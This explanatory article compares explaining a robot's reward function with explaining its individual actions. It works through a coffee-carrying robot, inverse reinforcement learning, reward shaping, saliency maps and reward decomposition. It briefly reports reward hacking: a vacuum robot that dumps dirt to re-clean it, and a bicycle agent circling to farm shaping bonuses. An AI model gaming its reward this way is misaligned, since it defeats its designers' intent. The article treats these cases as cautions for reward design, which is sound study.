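# Explaining an AI agent's reward function to its human partner, and how this differs from explaining its actions

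## What is an agent's reward function, and who needs it explained?

A reward function gives a numerical score to the situations an agent can be in, or to the actions it can take. An agent that plans with a reward function looks for the behaviour with the highest total score, so the function amounts to the agent's objective. Explaining a reward function means telling a person what the function rewards and how much. Work on this subject belongs to explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who deal with them. Most of this work comes from human-robot interaction, where a person and a machine share a task.

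People usually ask a machine why it did something, such as stopping or turning left. The answer is an action explanation, which explains why the agent did, or would do, a particular thing in a particular state. A reward explanation describes the objective behind all the agent's actions. A person can hear a true and clear action explanation and still know little about that objective.

### States, actions and rewards

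Researchers mostly describe such agents with a model called a Markov decision process. A state is the situation at one moment, such as which part of the floor a robot is on and where the furniture stands. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A transition takes the agent from one state to the next and may involve chance. In the grid experiments in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), for example, 30% of the agent's moves failed and sent it in a random direction. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

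A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete route. A policy covers more than any one trajectory because it also determines what the agent would do in states it never reaches.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show how an agent gets from scores to a policy. The example minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards, which is equivalent with the sign reversed. An agent has to cross a map of eight points, and each link between points has a cost. The path with the fewest moves takes three and costs 19, but a path with five moves is better because it costs 18. The agent finds this out by working backwards from the goal, computing the lowest cost of reaching the goal from each point. At any point, the best move is the one with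 the smallest total when its own cost is added to the lowest remaining cost from the point it leads to.

In terms of reward, that sum is the Q-value. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected total reward if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as it can from then on. "Expected" means averaged over any randomness in the transitions. An agent with the right Q-values doesn't need to look further ahead and can take the action with the highest Q-value.

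It remains to say where the scores come from. A common answer, and the one Abbeel and Ng use, is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state s, which are measurable aspects of a situation that the reward depends on, such as distance to a laptop. The list w holds a weight for each feature, a number for how much that feature counts. The reward is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. In Abbeel and Ng's example of motorway driving, a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a mild preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. These considerations are the features, and the weights determine how the driver settles conflicts between them.

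With a weighted sum, the reward for a whole trajectory depends only on the total of each feature along it. Each total is multiplied by that feature's weight, and the results are added together (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026, *Robots That Know What to Ask*). Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, limit their work on reward explanations to linear functions of this kind.

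### A robot carrying coffee

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a room whose floor is divided into a grid. Its reward function has three weights: −1 for every step, a further −1.5 if the step is into a cell beside a laptop, and a further −4 if the cell is beside a person. A step into a cell beside neither scores −1, and a step into a cell beside only a laptop scores −2.5.

In room A the robot has two routes to choose from, and neither passes a person.

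| Route in room A | Steps | Cells beside the laptop | Cells beside a person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The detour is cheaper by 1, so the robot goes round. If the two routes part at the very first step, the Q-value of stepping towards the laptop is −9 and that of stepping towards the detour is −8. (After a first step towards the laptop the robot could still change course, but a step out, a step back and then the whole detour would cost at least 10. So −9 really is the best it can do after that step.)

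### Two answers to one question

The robot's human partner watches it take the long way and asks: why did you go round?

One possible answer is "the short route passes the laptop". This is a good action explanation because the partner can use it straight away. They can move the laptop, which gives the short route a total penalty of 6, and the robot will then take it. They can leave the laptop where it is and expect the same detour tomorrow. Or they can object that the laptop is broken and nobody minds if it gets wet.

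The other possible answer gives the objective, which is a penalty of 1 for each step, 1.5 for each cell beside a laptop and 4 for each cell beside a person. The partner can then work out the total penalty for a route in a room the robot has never entered. Suppose the detour in another room takes four extra steps instead of two. Its total penalty is then 10, while the route past the laptop still totals 9, so the robot will carry the coffee past the laptop. A partner who had heard only the first answer might well have expected the robot to avoid laptops altogether. From the objective, the partner also learns that a cell beside a person carries the same penalty as four steps, which had no effect on what happened in room A. If that penalty seems too low, they can say so before anyone is in the robot's way.

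Unlike the first answer, however, the second requires arithmetic. It is of little use for prediction until somebody adds up the score for each route. Sanneman and Shah allow that people may understand every feature and weight and still fail to turn them into a plan.

Which answer is better depends on what the partner needs to know. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) uses a scheme from human factors research in which the user of a self-driving car should know what the system decided, why it decided that, and what it will decide in a similar state later on. "The short route passes the laptop" explains why the agent made its decision. It also helps the partner predict later decisions in situations like room A, but the three weights are useful for predicting decisions in other situations.

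### When only the human knows the reward

So far the robot has had its reward function from the start, but often nobody can supply one. Abbeel and Ng say they drive competently but would not trust themselves to write down the weights for "driving well". A driver's goal can be described in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but a planner can't use that description because it needs the objective as a function of states. Showing a learner how to drive is much easier than telling them the reward function.

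Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, along with its main difficulty, which is that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A robot may face this problem when it observes a person, and a person faces it when watching a robot to work out what it is trying to achieve.

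*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the robot's task of learning a human's reward function as a two-player game. The human and the robot act in the same world, and both are rewarded according to the human's reward function. The human knows that function, while the robot starts with a set of possibilities, has an estimate of how likely each one is, and must learn the rest from what the human does. This is the value alignment setting. The robot is supposed to help satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. The paper points out that a robot that learns from someone's morning routine that they want coffee should not come to want coffee itself; it should bring them coffee.

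In this game, a person can sometimes do better by acting differently from how they would act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person and a robot who make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot goes second and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, then working alone they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that starts by treating every preference as equally likely will take two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference for paperclips. It will make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to this person, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person would do better to give up the 0.04 and make one of each, provided that the robot takes this as a sign that they value the two almost equally.

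To choose the most instructive action, the person has to keep track of the robot's current estimate of the reward. Sanneman and Shah doubt that people can always do this, given the limits of attention and memory, so they propose that the robot report its estimate. In the coffee example, the robot would report weights of 1, 1.5 and 4, and its partner could see immediately that the weight for the laptop is wrong. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), is based on this two-way exchange, in which the person teaches the robot and the robot keeps the person informed of what it has learned.

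Some teams have no single true reward function. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) deals with a robot that makes recommendations to a person, where the robot and the person each have their own reward function. A reward explanation can still reveal a difference between the two functions, but it cannot determine which one should change.

### Who needs the explanation

Surveys of explainable AI sort its audience by role. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists developers who debug a model, business owners who assess what it can do and whether it complies with the rules, people who make decisions with its help, people who are affected by those decisions and may want to contest them, and regulators who audit it. For an agent that plans with a reward function, the teacher, the teammate and the designer matter most. One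 person may fill several of these roles in a day, but will have a different question in each.

A person correcting a robot wants to know what it has got wrong about what they want. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), the person makes corrections by hand. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee, the person would like the cup closer to the table, and they push the arm back when it strays too far from the path they have in mind. The robot has the right list of features from the outset and lacks only the person's objective. Such a teacher needs to hear the robot's current estimate of that objective, and above all where the estimate is uncertain. An example from Merker and colleagues shows why. Somebody demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright, and its distance from a nearby laptop varies. The robot cannot tell whether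 the laptop is unimportant or the demonstrator had too much else to attend to. The method Merker and colleagues propose looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, since people tend to hold steady whatever they are attending to. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for further demonstrations with that in mind.

A teammate needs to predict what the robot will do next, including in places where they have never seen it work. They need not approve of the reward function, and may have no power to change it, but they do have to plan around it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) models how a person makes such a prediction. The person watches demonstrations, infers approximate reward weights from them, and then plans with those weights as the robot would. Someone watching a robot vacuum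 cleaner, for example, might infer how much extra distance it will travel to stay away from the furniture. In this model, a prediction can fail because the person has the wrong weights or because they plan badly with the right ones. Explaining the reward function in numbers fixes only the first problem.

Even designers who wrote a reward function may need it explained, because a rule can look harmless and still not be the one they meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, in which a vacuum robot earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Abbeel and Ng report that engineers often adjust a reward function by hand until the robot behaves as they wish, but this only checks its behaviour in the situations somebody has watched. A designer who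 tested the coffee robot only in room A would see the same detour whether the weight for people was 4, 40 or zero.

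## Why can an agent's objective not be read off its actions?

The coffee robot's partner has watched it go round the laptop in room A and wants to know how heavily laptops count in its reward. The short route has a penalty of 6 for its steps plus twice the laptop weight, and the detour has a penalty of 8, so the robot takes the detour for any laptop weight above 1. The robot's actual weight is 1.5, which makes the penalties 9 and 8. A weight of 10 would make them 26 and 8, but the partner would see the same eight steps. The partner also can't infer the weight on people from this route.

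Watching the robot for longer doesn't help, because it will take the same eight steps tomorrow. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that when two reward functions produce the same behaviour, an observer cannot tell them apart from any number of demonstrations. They call such a reward partially identifiable, meaning that the behaviour narrows the possibilities only to a set of reward functions. It then matters how large the set is and whether its members ever lead to different behaviour.

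### Rewards that fit any behaviour

The set of reward functions that fit the behaviour always includes the one that scores everything zero. Under that function every route has the same total, so all of them are optimal, including the detour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. An observer could rule out the zero reward by requiring that the observed behaviour be the only optimal one. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on their paper, points out that reward functions arbitrarily close to zero still pass this test.

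Dividing the coffee robot's three weights by a thousand changes the totals in room A to 0.009 and 0.008, so the detour still has the lower total. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which route has the lowest total, in any room. An observer can therefore at best infer the ratios between the weights from the robot's behaviour, for example that the extra penalty for a laptop cell is one and a half times the penalty for a step.

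Adding the same amount to the reward for every step can change what an agent does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that go on acting forever, and for them an added constant makes no difference because every course of action collects it equally. The coffee robot stops when it arrives, so it collects the constant more times on a longer route. If the penalty for each step were 2 instead of 1, the penalties would total 15 on the short route and 16 on the detour, and the robot would take the short route past the laptop.

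Cao and colleagues also mention a reward function that gives the agent a positive reward for the action it takes in each state and zero for all others. For the coffee robot, a similar function would give a penalty of 1 for every move except the one it makes from each cell. This fits the robot's behavior perfectly, but it only rewrites the policy as scores, so it doesn't help predict what the robot would do in a room where nobody has seen it move.

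Ng and Russell address this by preferring some candidate reward functions over others. One of their rules picks the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In room A the gap between the two routes is twice the laptop weight minus 2, so this rule would set the laptop weight as high as the observer allows. Another rule penalises large rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this favours reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states. Applied to the robot's weights, that preference would set the weight on people to zero, because nothing in room A requires a non-zero one. Each rule gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on which reward functions the observer prefers, and both answers are wrong here.

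### Potential-based shaping

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell found a much larger family of reward functions that share the same optimal policies. They were studying reward shaping, which adds extra rewards so that an agent learns faster. Shaping can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, describes a bicycle that earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per move. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, the bicycle can keep gaining reward by riding in a circle. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998. Their learning agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal but had not punished it for driving away.

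The cure is to take back on the way out what the agent gained on the way in. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. The coffee robot doesn't discount, so its γ is 1. The extra rewards along a route then add up to the potential of the goal minus the potential of the start, because each potential in between is added once and subtracted once. Every route between the same two points therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best route doesn't change.

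The general proof, which Klassen sets out line by line, uses Q-values. With discounting, and with E for the average over chance, they satisfy this equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The immediate reward on the right is now R + F, and Q − Φ stands where Q stood before. So Q − Φ gives the Q-values for the shaped reward. In any one state, shaping has lowered the Q-value of every action by the same Φ(s), and the best action is still the best. (With γ equal to 1, the end state needs a potential of zero.)

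Shaping can make a reward function unrecognisable. Suppose the potential of each cell in room A is minus the smallest total penalty for reaching the goal from there, so that the starting cell has a potential of −8. Every step of the detour now scores 0, because the gain of 1 in potential cancels the step's penalty of 1. The first step towards the laptop scores −1, which is the old Q-value of −9 plus 8. All the later steps on that route score 0, including the two beside the laptop. A person reading these scores would see a single penalty at the fork and nothing to indicate a laptop. The robot would still behave exactly as before, so two reward functions can be interchangeable for a planner even when only one of them is informative to a person.

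Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than rescaling or shaping may produce a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, adds that their proof needs an assumption about the transitions, which later work has weakened. Raising the laptop weight from 1.5 to 10 is neither rescaling nor shaping, so although it doesn't change the route in room A, it may change the route in the next room.

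### The same reward in another room

In room B the short route again has six steps and two cells beside the laptop, but the detour takes twelve steps.

| Laptop weight | Room A: past the laptop | Room A: detour | Room B: past the laptop | Room B: detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 | **8** | **9** | 12 |
| 10 | 26 | **8** | 26 | **12** |

The bold figures mark the route each robot takes. The robot with a laptop weight of 1.5 now carries the coffee past the laptop, while the one with a weight of 10 still goes round it. A partner who learned from room A that "it goes round laptops" will predict only the second robot correctly, and can't tell from what they saw there which robot they have. If they have the first, they may well think something has gone wrong with it, even though its reward function hasn't changed.

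Economists know this difficulty as the Lucas critique, which Cao and colleagues cite as a reason for wanting to know the reward itself. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical models of people's decisions break down when a government changes its policy, because people were responding to the old policy. A reward function that fits an agent's observed behaviour is enough to imitate the agent in its current circumstances, but Cao and colleagues argue that predicting what it will do in changed circumstances may require knowing the specific reward it faces.

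Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, give an example where the difference could do harm. A self-driving car learns from a driver who always stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs. At least four reward functions fit this behavior, so the car may have learned to stop for pedestrians and ignore dogs, to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, to stop for pedestrians or dogs, or to stop for any object, including leaves and plastic bags. The driver wants it to stop for pedestrians or dogs. Dogs seldom cross a road alone, so the training data may never separate these possibilities, and the car may fail to stop when one does. If the driver could see the reward function, a low weight on dogs would reveal the problem beforehand.

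A change in how the world works can have the same effect as a change in layout. Suppose each cell beside the laptop carries a one-in-ten chance of a spill. A flat penalty of 1.5 for being in the cell and a penalty of 15 for an actual spill then have the same expected value, and the robot behaves identically under either. Now its partner puts a lid on the cup so that it cannot spill. The short route's total penalty is still 9 under the flat penalty, so the robot still goes round, but it falls to 6 under the spill penalty, so the robot takes the short route.

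Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transitions differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function can fit the old Q-values perfectly and still assign any expected reward in the new environment. The result holds for reward functions that can score the outcome of an action, as the spill penalty does, but not for those that depend only on the current state and action.

### How much more a full policy reveals

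The partner in room A has seen only one route, which is a small part of the robot's policy. They could learn more by placing the robot one step along the short route, before the cells beside the laptop. From there, going back and taking the detour would carry a total penalty of 9. Carrying on would carry a penalty of 8 if the laptop weight is 1.5, and 25 if it is 10. So the robot with a weight of 1.5 would carry on and the one with a weight of 10 would turn round, but neither would ever have entered that cell on its own.

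Skalse and colleagues show that if an observer sees only the states an optimal agent visits, the rewards in the other states can take any value that is not high enough to draw the agent off its route.

They also work out which reward functions remain possible when the observer knows the best actions in every state. Each state can be assigned any number as the total reward still to come from there. A reward function fits if, in every state, the best actions yield a total equal to that number and all other actions yield less. How much less doesn't matter, because the agent never takes a worse action, whether it is worse by 0.1 or by 1,000.

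An agent's actions reveal more about its objective if it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the robot chose each route with probability proportional to e raised to minus the route's cost, so that it sometimes took the higher-cost one. In room A, a robot with a laptop weight of 1.5 would walk past the laptop on about 27% of trips, while one with a weight of 10 would do so about once in 66 million trips. The frequency of this mistake would let an observer distinguish weights that the detour alone could not. Skalse and colleagues show that for agents that err in roughly this way, and whose error rate the observer knows, the remaining ambiguity shrinks to shaping and to trades between outcomes like the one between the flat penalty and the spill penalty.

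A planner that always takes the best route makes no mistakes from which its partner could infer its objective. People do make mistakes, but Skalse and colleagues warn that human demonstrations rarely follow the formula used to interpret them. For example, a teacher's lapse of attention can look just like indifference.

### What several rooms can settle

A partner who has watched the robot in both rooms can narrow down the laptop weight. The robot went around the laptop in room A, so the weight is at least 1, and it walked past the laptop in room B, so the weight is at most 3. A room where the detour takes four extra steps would split that range at 2, and each further well-chosen room would narrow it again. But the partner can't learn anything about the weight on people from these rooms unless someone is sitting beside one of the routes.

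Amin and Singh develop this idea in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their experimenter chooses the environments and, when free to build any environment at all, can close in on the reward by binary search. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. An experimenter who has to work with a fixed stock of environments can at best try them all, and whatever ambiguity is left then stays. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same thought to human experts, by choosing a sequence of environments for the expert to act in. (An agent that wants to make its reward known can instead choose which behaviour to show.)

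Cao and colleagues find that, for a certain kind of agent, observing it in two environments can be enough to identify its reward function, but one is too few. In a room with 30 cells and four possible moves from each, there are 120 rewards to find. The agent gets a small bonus for keeping its choices random, so it tries every move now and then, and an observer can record how often. The four frequencies in each cell must add up to one, so they provide only three independent numbers. The observer therefore has 90 numbers for 120 unknowns. The missing number for each cell is the value of being there, which can't be read directly from the agent's policy. Without it, the observer can't tell whether the agent favors a move for its immediate reward or for the position it leads to.

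A second environment with the same scores gives the observer another 90 numbers. These are enough to recover the reward function up to an added constant if moves lead to sufficiently different places in the two environments or if the agents discount the future differently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when two such environments are enough.

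This encouraging result holds only if the observer knows the agent's choice frequencies in every state, its degree of randomness and its discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where the discount factors are unknown. In a toy environment with two experts, the researchers could find a reward function that reproduced both experts' behaviour for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40% of those reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. A partner who misjudges how far ahead the robot looks can therefore find a reward function that explains all the behaviour seen so far but fails on a new task.

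Checking a reward function is easier than discovering one. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) assume that the human already knows which reward function the robot should have and only wants to test whether its behaviour is good enough by that standard. They prove that two specially built environments are enough for a test that covers every environment with the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build the environments the proof requires and read off the robot's entire policy in them. Someone sharing a living room with a coffee robot can do neither, but could ask for the three weights.

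### From the weights to the action

A partner who knows the weights and has a map of the room still has to work out the robot's route, but has all the information needed to do so unless two routes tie. With a laptop weight of exactly 1, for example, both routes in room A would have a total penalty of 8, and the reward function would not determine which one the robot takes.

In rooms A and B this takes two sums, because the description has already reduced each room to two routes. On a real floor, a person would have to work out the possible routes first. If the goal is three cells across and three cells up on an open grid, there are 20 routes of six steps, plus any detours. If it is nine across and nine up, there are 48,620 shortest routes. A planning program avoids listing them all by working backwards from the goal, but a person using that method would have to repeat the calculation for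 every cell. They will probably compare two or three routes that look sensible instead, and their prediction will fail whenever the best route isn't among them.

Working out behaviour from reward weights can be demanding even for a computer. Brown and colleagues consider checking a robot by taking its weights, solving for its optimal policy and evaluating that policy. They call this "computationally demanding" and design their tests to avoid it. A person predicting what the robot will do must also know other things, such as whether its camera has detected the laptop. Both the check and the prediction assume that the robot plans with the reward function it reports, which is far from certain for a trained neural network.

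A partner who has seen only the detour in room A lacks information, and can't deduce a weight of 1.5 from eight steps however long they think. If a partner has the right weights but plans badly, they lack only the result of a calculation the robot has already done, and the robot can tell them that result. So it makes sense to give the weights together with the route that follows from them in the room at hand.

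### When a partner can do without the reward

A partner who only wants to predict the robot in room A doesn't need to know the weights. "It goes round" is correct every time and requires no arithmetic, whether the laptop weight is 1.5 or 10.

The theory supports this objection. Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert it imitates, as measured by the expert's reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Skalse and colleagues similarly found that, for most of the data sources they study, the ambiguity is harmless if the only purpose is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. For a partner in that position, a reward explanation takes effort and doesn't improve their predictions.

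But the environment has to be fixed in a strict sense, including where people are. Suppose a colleague sits down next to one cell of the detour in room A and nothing else changes. The weight of 4 on people raises the detour's total penalty from 8 to 12, so the robot carries its coffee past the laptop instead, for a penalty of 9. If the weight were 0.5, the detour's penalty would be 8.5 and the robot would still go round. To predict the route, the partner now needs to know a weight that had no effect on anything they had seen before, so the rule "it goes round" was safe only for the arrangements of people and laptops they had already watched.

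The objection therefore holds when a robot has a settled reward function and repeats a routine, and its partner has seen it in every situation that will come up. A delivery robot in a closed corridor may come close to that. The objection doesn't hold for a teacher or designer if the robot will work elsewhere. Even if they never leave room A, they have to judge how it will behave in rooms they haven't seen.

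## What do explanations of actions tell a partner about the objective?

The coffee robot's partner probably has a theory about the detour before anyone explains it. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, collected such theories by showing people videos of agents learning by reward and asking what they thought was happening. The researchers interviewed nine people about an agent that had to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. One inference was that the agent aimed to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward had no term for safety.

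In a follow-up study, 34 people watched a cleaning robot in a room full of vases and a robot arm pushing a box of medicine towards a patient. They gave 816 written answers, which the researchers sorted into inferences about the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. The arm earned reward only for bringing the box closer and for delivering it. Although the briefing had described the reward structure, people added goals of their own, such as placing the medicine "safely". The questionnaire asked directly about goals, so the answers can't show how often people think about goals unprompted. In the interviews, 23 of 264 statements concerned goals and 50 concerned decisions.

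By the time someone explains the detour, the partner may therefore already believe that the robot is afraid of spilling coffee. Whether the explanation corrects that belief depends on what information it contains.

### Which inputs affected the choice

A saliency map is a picture of the agent's input in which brighter parts had more effect on its choice. One way to make such a map is to change one object at a time and record how much the agent's Q-values change. Removing the laptop from room A raises the Q-value of stepping towards the short route from −9 to −6, so the laptop is bright on the map. Removing a chair in the corner changes nothing, so the chair is dark.

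The route alone did not tell the partner this, since the robot might have been avoiding a rug. But the laptop's brightness is a poor guide to its weight in the reward function. If the weight were 10, a robot that had stepped towards the laptop would do best to turn round and take the detour, for a total penalty of 10. Removing the laptop would then raise the Q-value from −10 to −6, a change of 4 instead of 3. A weight nearly seven times as large would therefore make the laptop only a third brighter. The map also doesn't show whether the laptop attracts or repels the robot. The laptop would be bright even if the robot earned reward for being near it, so the partner would have to work out the direction from the route. The map contains nothing about the weight on people, because there is nobody in the room.

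In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), object saliency maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting what a Pacman agent would do. The maps did change people's guesses, though. In one test, 60% of those with maps expected Pacman to keep moving down, while 75% of those with screenshots expected it to turn left, nearly all of them because of a cherry there.

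Experts can misread the maps as well. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists claims about agents that researchers had drawn from saliency maps, and notes whether anybody had tested them. For example, nobody had run an experiment to test the claim that an agent in a car game "fixates on the countdown" when it is close to victory.

### Why this route and not the other

When the partner asks why the robot took the detour, they usually want to know why it didn't take the short route. A contrastive explanation answers by naming a difference between the two routes, in this case that only the short one passes the laptop.

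A causal explanation adds the links between the action and the reward. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a model of which variables affect which others to answer "why A?" and "why not A?". The paper treats rewards as a proxy for the agent's goals, but says that rewards alone are usually an incomplete explanation because they aren't attached to variables. Its explanations therefore include the aspects of the state that trigger the reward, and leave out some of the other causes to avoid overwhelming the listener. For the coffee robot, the explanation would be that the detour avoids the two cells beside the laptop, each of which carries a penalty.

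The partner now knows which feature mattered and in which direction, but still doesn't know how much. The explanation would be true for any laptop weight above 1, so it narrows the range of possible weights no further than the detour did.

A counterfactual explanation describes a situation in which the agent would have acted differently, which can reveal more. Suppose the partner learns that the robot would have taken the short route if the detour had been ten steps long. That limits the laptop weight to at most 2, just as watching the robot in a second room would. But "I would have gone straight on if the laptop hadn't been there" is an equally good counterfactual, and it only repeats the contrastive explanation.

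Existing methods don't pick the more informative of the two changes. The method in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) looks for the smallest change to the picture that would change the agent's action, so it would favor deleting a laptop over rebuilding a room. Its altered pictures changed the action in only 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent. They still helped people work out which object mattered most to each of three Pacman agents with different reward functions. People who saw the altered pictures scored 1.65 out of 3 on average, compared with 0.8 for people who saw only the original scenes. But the altered pictures didn't make people better at choosing an agent for a given purpose, such as surviving longer.

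A verbal rationalisation justifies an action in the words a person might use, such as "I went round so as not to spill coffee on the laptop". This sounds more like an objective than anything above, and it would suit a partner who already thinks the robot is worried about spills. But an explanation can be plausible without coming from the calculation that produced the action. The robot's reward function has a flat penalty for being beside a laptop and no term for spills, so a partner who believed the rationalisation would wrongly expect a lid on the cup to change the route. (Written reasoning by a language model raises the same doubt.)

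### What the agent expects to happen

Some explanations show the consequences of an action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) show two futures in one video. In one, the agent takes the action it chose. In the other, the software makes it take its second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy for seven more steps. The coffee robot's partner would see an eight-step route that avoids the laptop and the start of a six-step route that passes it. They would know which options the robot was choosing between, but not how many extra steps it would take to avoid one laptop cell.

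If the laptop weight were 10, they might not even see that much. After the forced step towards the laptop, the robot would turn round and take the detour, so neither future would include a cell beside the laptop. Amitai and colleagues had this problem with simulated cars on a motorway. When they picked moments by the gaps between Q-values, the cars tended to return to their original path after one forced action, so the two futures looked almost the same.

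An agent can also forecast rewards instead of situations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers 16 works that present expected outcomes as states and 10 that present them as rewards. For the detour, the coffee robot would forecast a penalty of 1 for each of the next eight steps, and the partner could not tell from this that there is a laptop in the room. A forecast for the short route would include two steps with a penalty of 2.5. The partner could work out the laptop weight from those only if they knew what the extra 1.5 was for.

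### Splitting the reward into components

Reward decomposition labels the rewards. Before the agent starts learning, a designer splits its reward function into named components that add up to the whole. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each component c, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Designers first used the split to make agents learn faster. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used it to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. They subtract the component Q-values of the rejected action from those of the chosen one and draw each difference as a bar. They call the result a reward difference explanation. For the first step in room A, it looks like this:

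| Component | Towards the detour | Towards the short route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | −8 | −6 | −2 |
| Laptop | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| People | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −8 | −9 | +1 |

The detour's two extra steps reduce the reward by 2, but it avoids two cells beside the laptop that would have reduced it by 3, so the detour is better by 1. This is still an action explanation because it explains one choice in one state, but it uses the terms of the reward function and gives amounts, so it is closer to a reward explanation than anything above. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as the one just mentioned, describes such explanations as giving information about the agent's objectives.

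With a dozen components, the bars would be hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. It also keeps just enough disadvantages to show why all those advantages are needed. In room A, that leaves the laptop on one side and the steps on the other.

A shorter list can mislead. Suppose a colleague sits down beside one cell of the short route, and the robot explains its choice by comparing the two complete routes. The detour now loses 2 on steps and gains 3 on the laptop and 4 on people. Either gain alone outweighs the loss, and the rule selects the larger one, so the robot mentions only the colleague. If the colleague then moves away, the partner will be surprised that the robot still takes the detour.

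### How the components can go wrong

The component Q-values have to describe what the agent will really do. Each one should satisfy this equation:

Q_c(s, a) = E[ R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a*) ]

Here R_c is the component's reward for the current step, and a* is the next action with the highest total over all components. Every component must use the same a*. An earlier method used, for each component, whichever next action was best for that component alone. In room A, that method would value a step towards the laptop at −6 for the steps component, as if the robot then carried straight on, and at 0 for the laptop component, as if it then turned back. The sum, −6, is higher than the detour's −8, so the robot would set off towards the laptop even though it can't both carry straight on and turn back.

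Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid world with gold and treasure. An agent trained with the earlier method stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its bars showed that the gold component gave a high value to staying in play and fetching the gold, because taking the treasure would have ended the episode. The treasure component's value was based on the treasure still being collected. They prove that with a shared next action, the components converge to the correct values, at least when the agent can store a separate value for every state and action.

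The bars can also reveal a problem in an agent that behaves well. In a simulated moon landing, the researchers' agents landed safely and consistently, but the bars showed that their choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards and hardly at all on the reward for landing or the penalty for crashing. A designer who only watched the landings would have had no reason to suspect this.

### Why the bars are not the weights

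Each bar is a feature's weight multiplied by the amount of that feature the agent expects to encounter. In room A the partner can work out the laptop's weight, because the map shows that the short route has two cells beside the laptop. The laptop bar is 3, so the weight is 1.5 per cell. This would be much harder if the agent looked hundreds of steps ahead, discounted later rewards and averaged over chance events.

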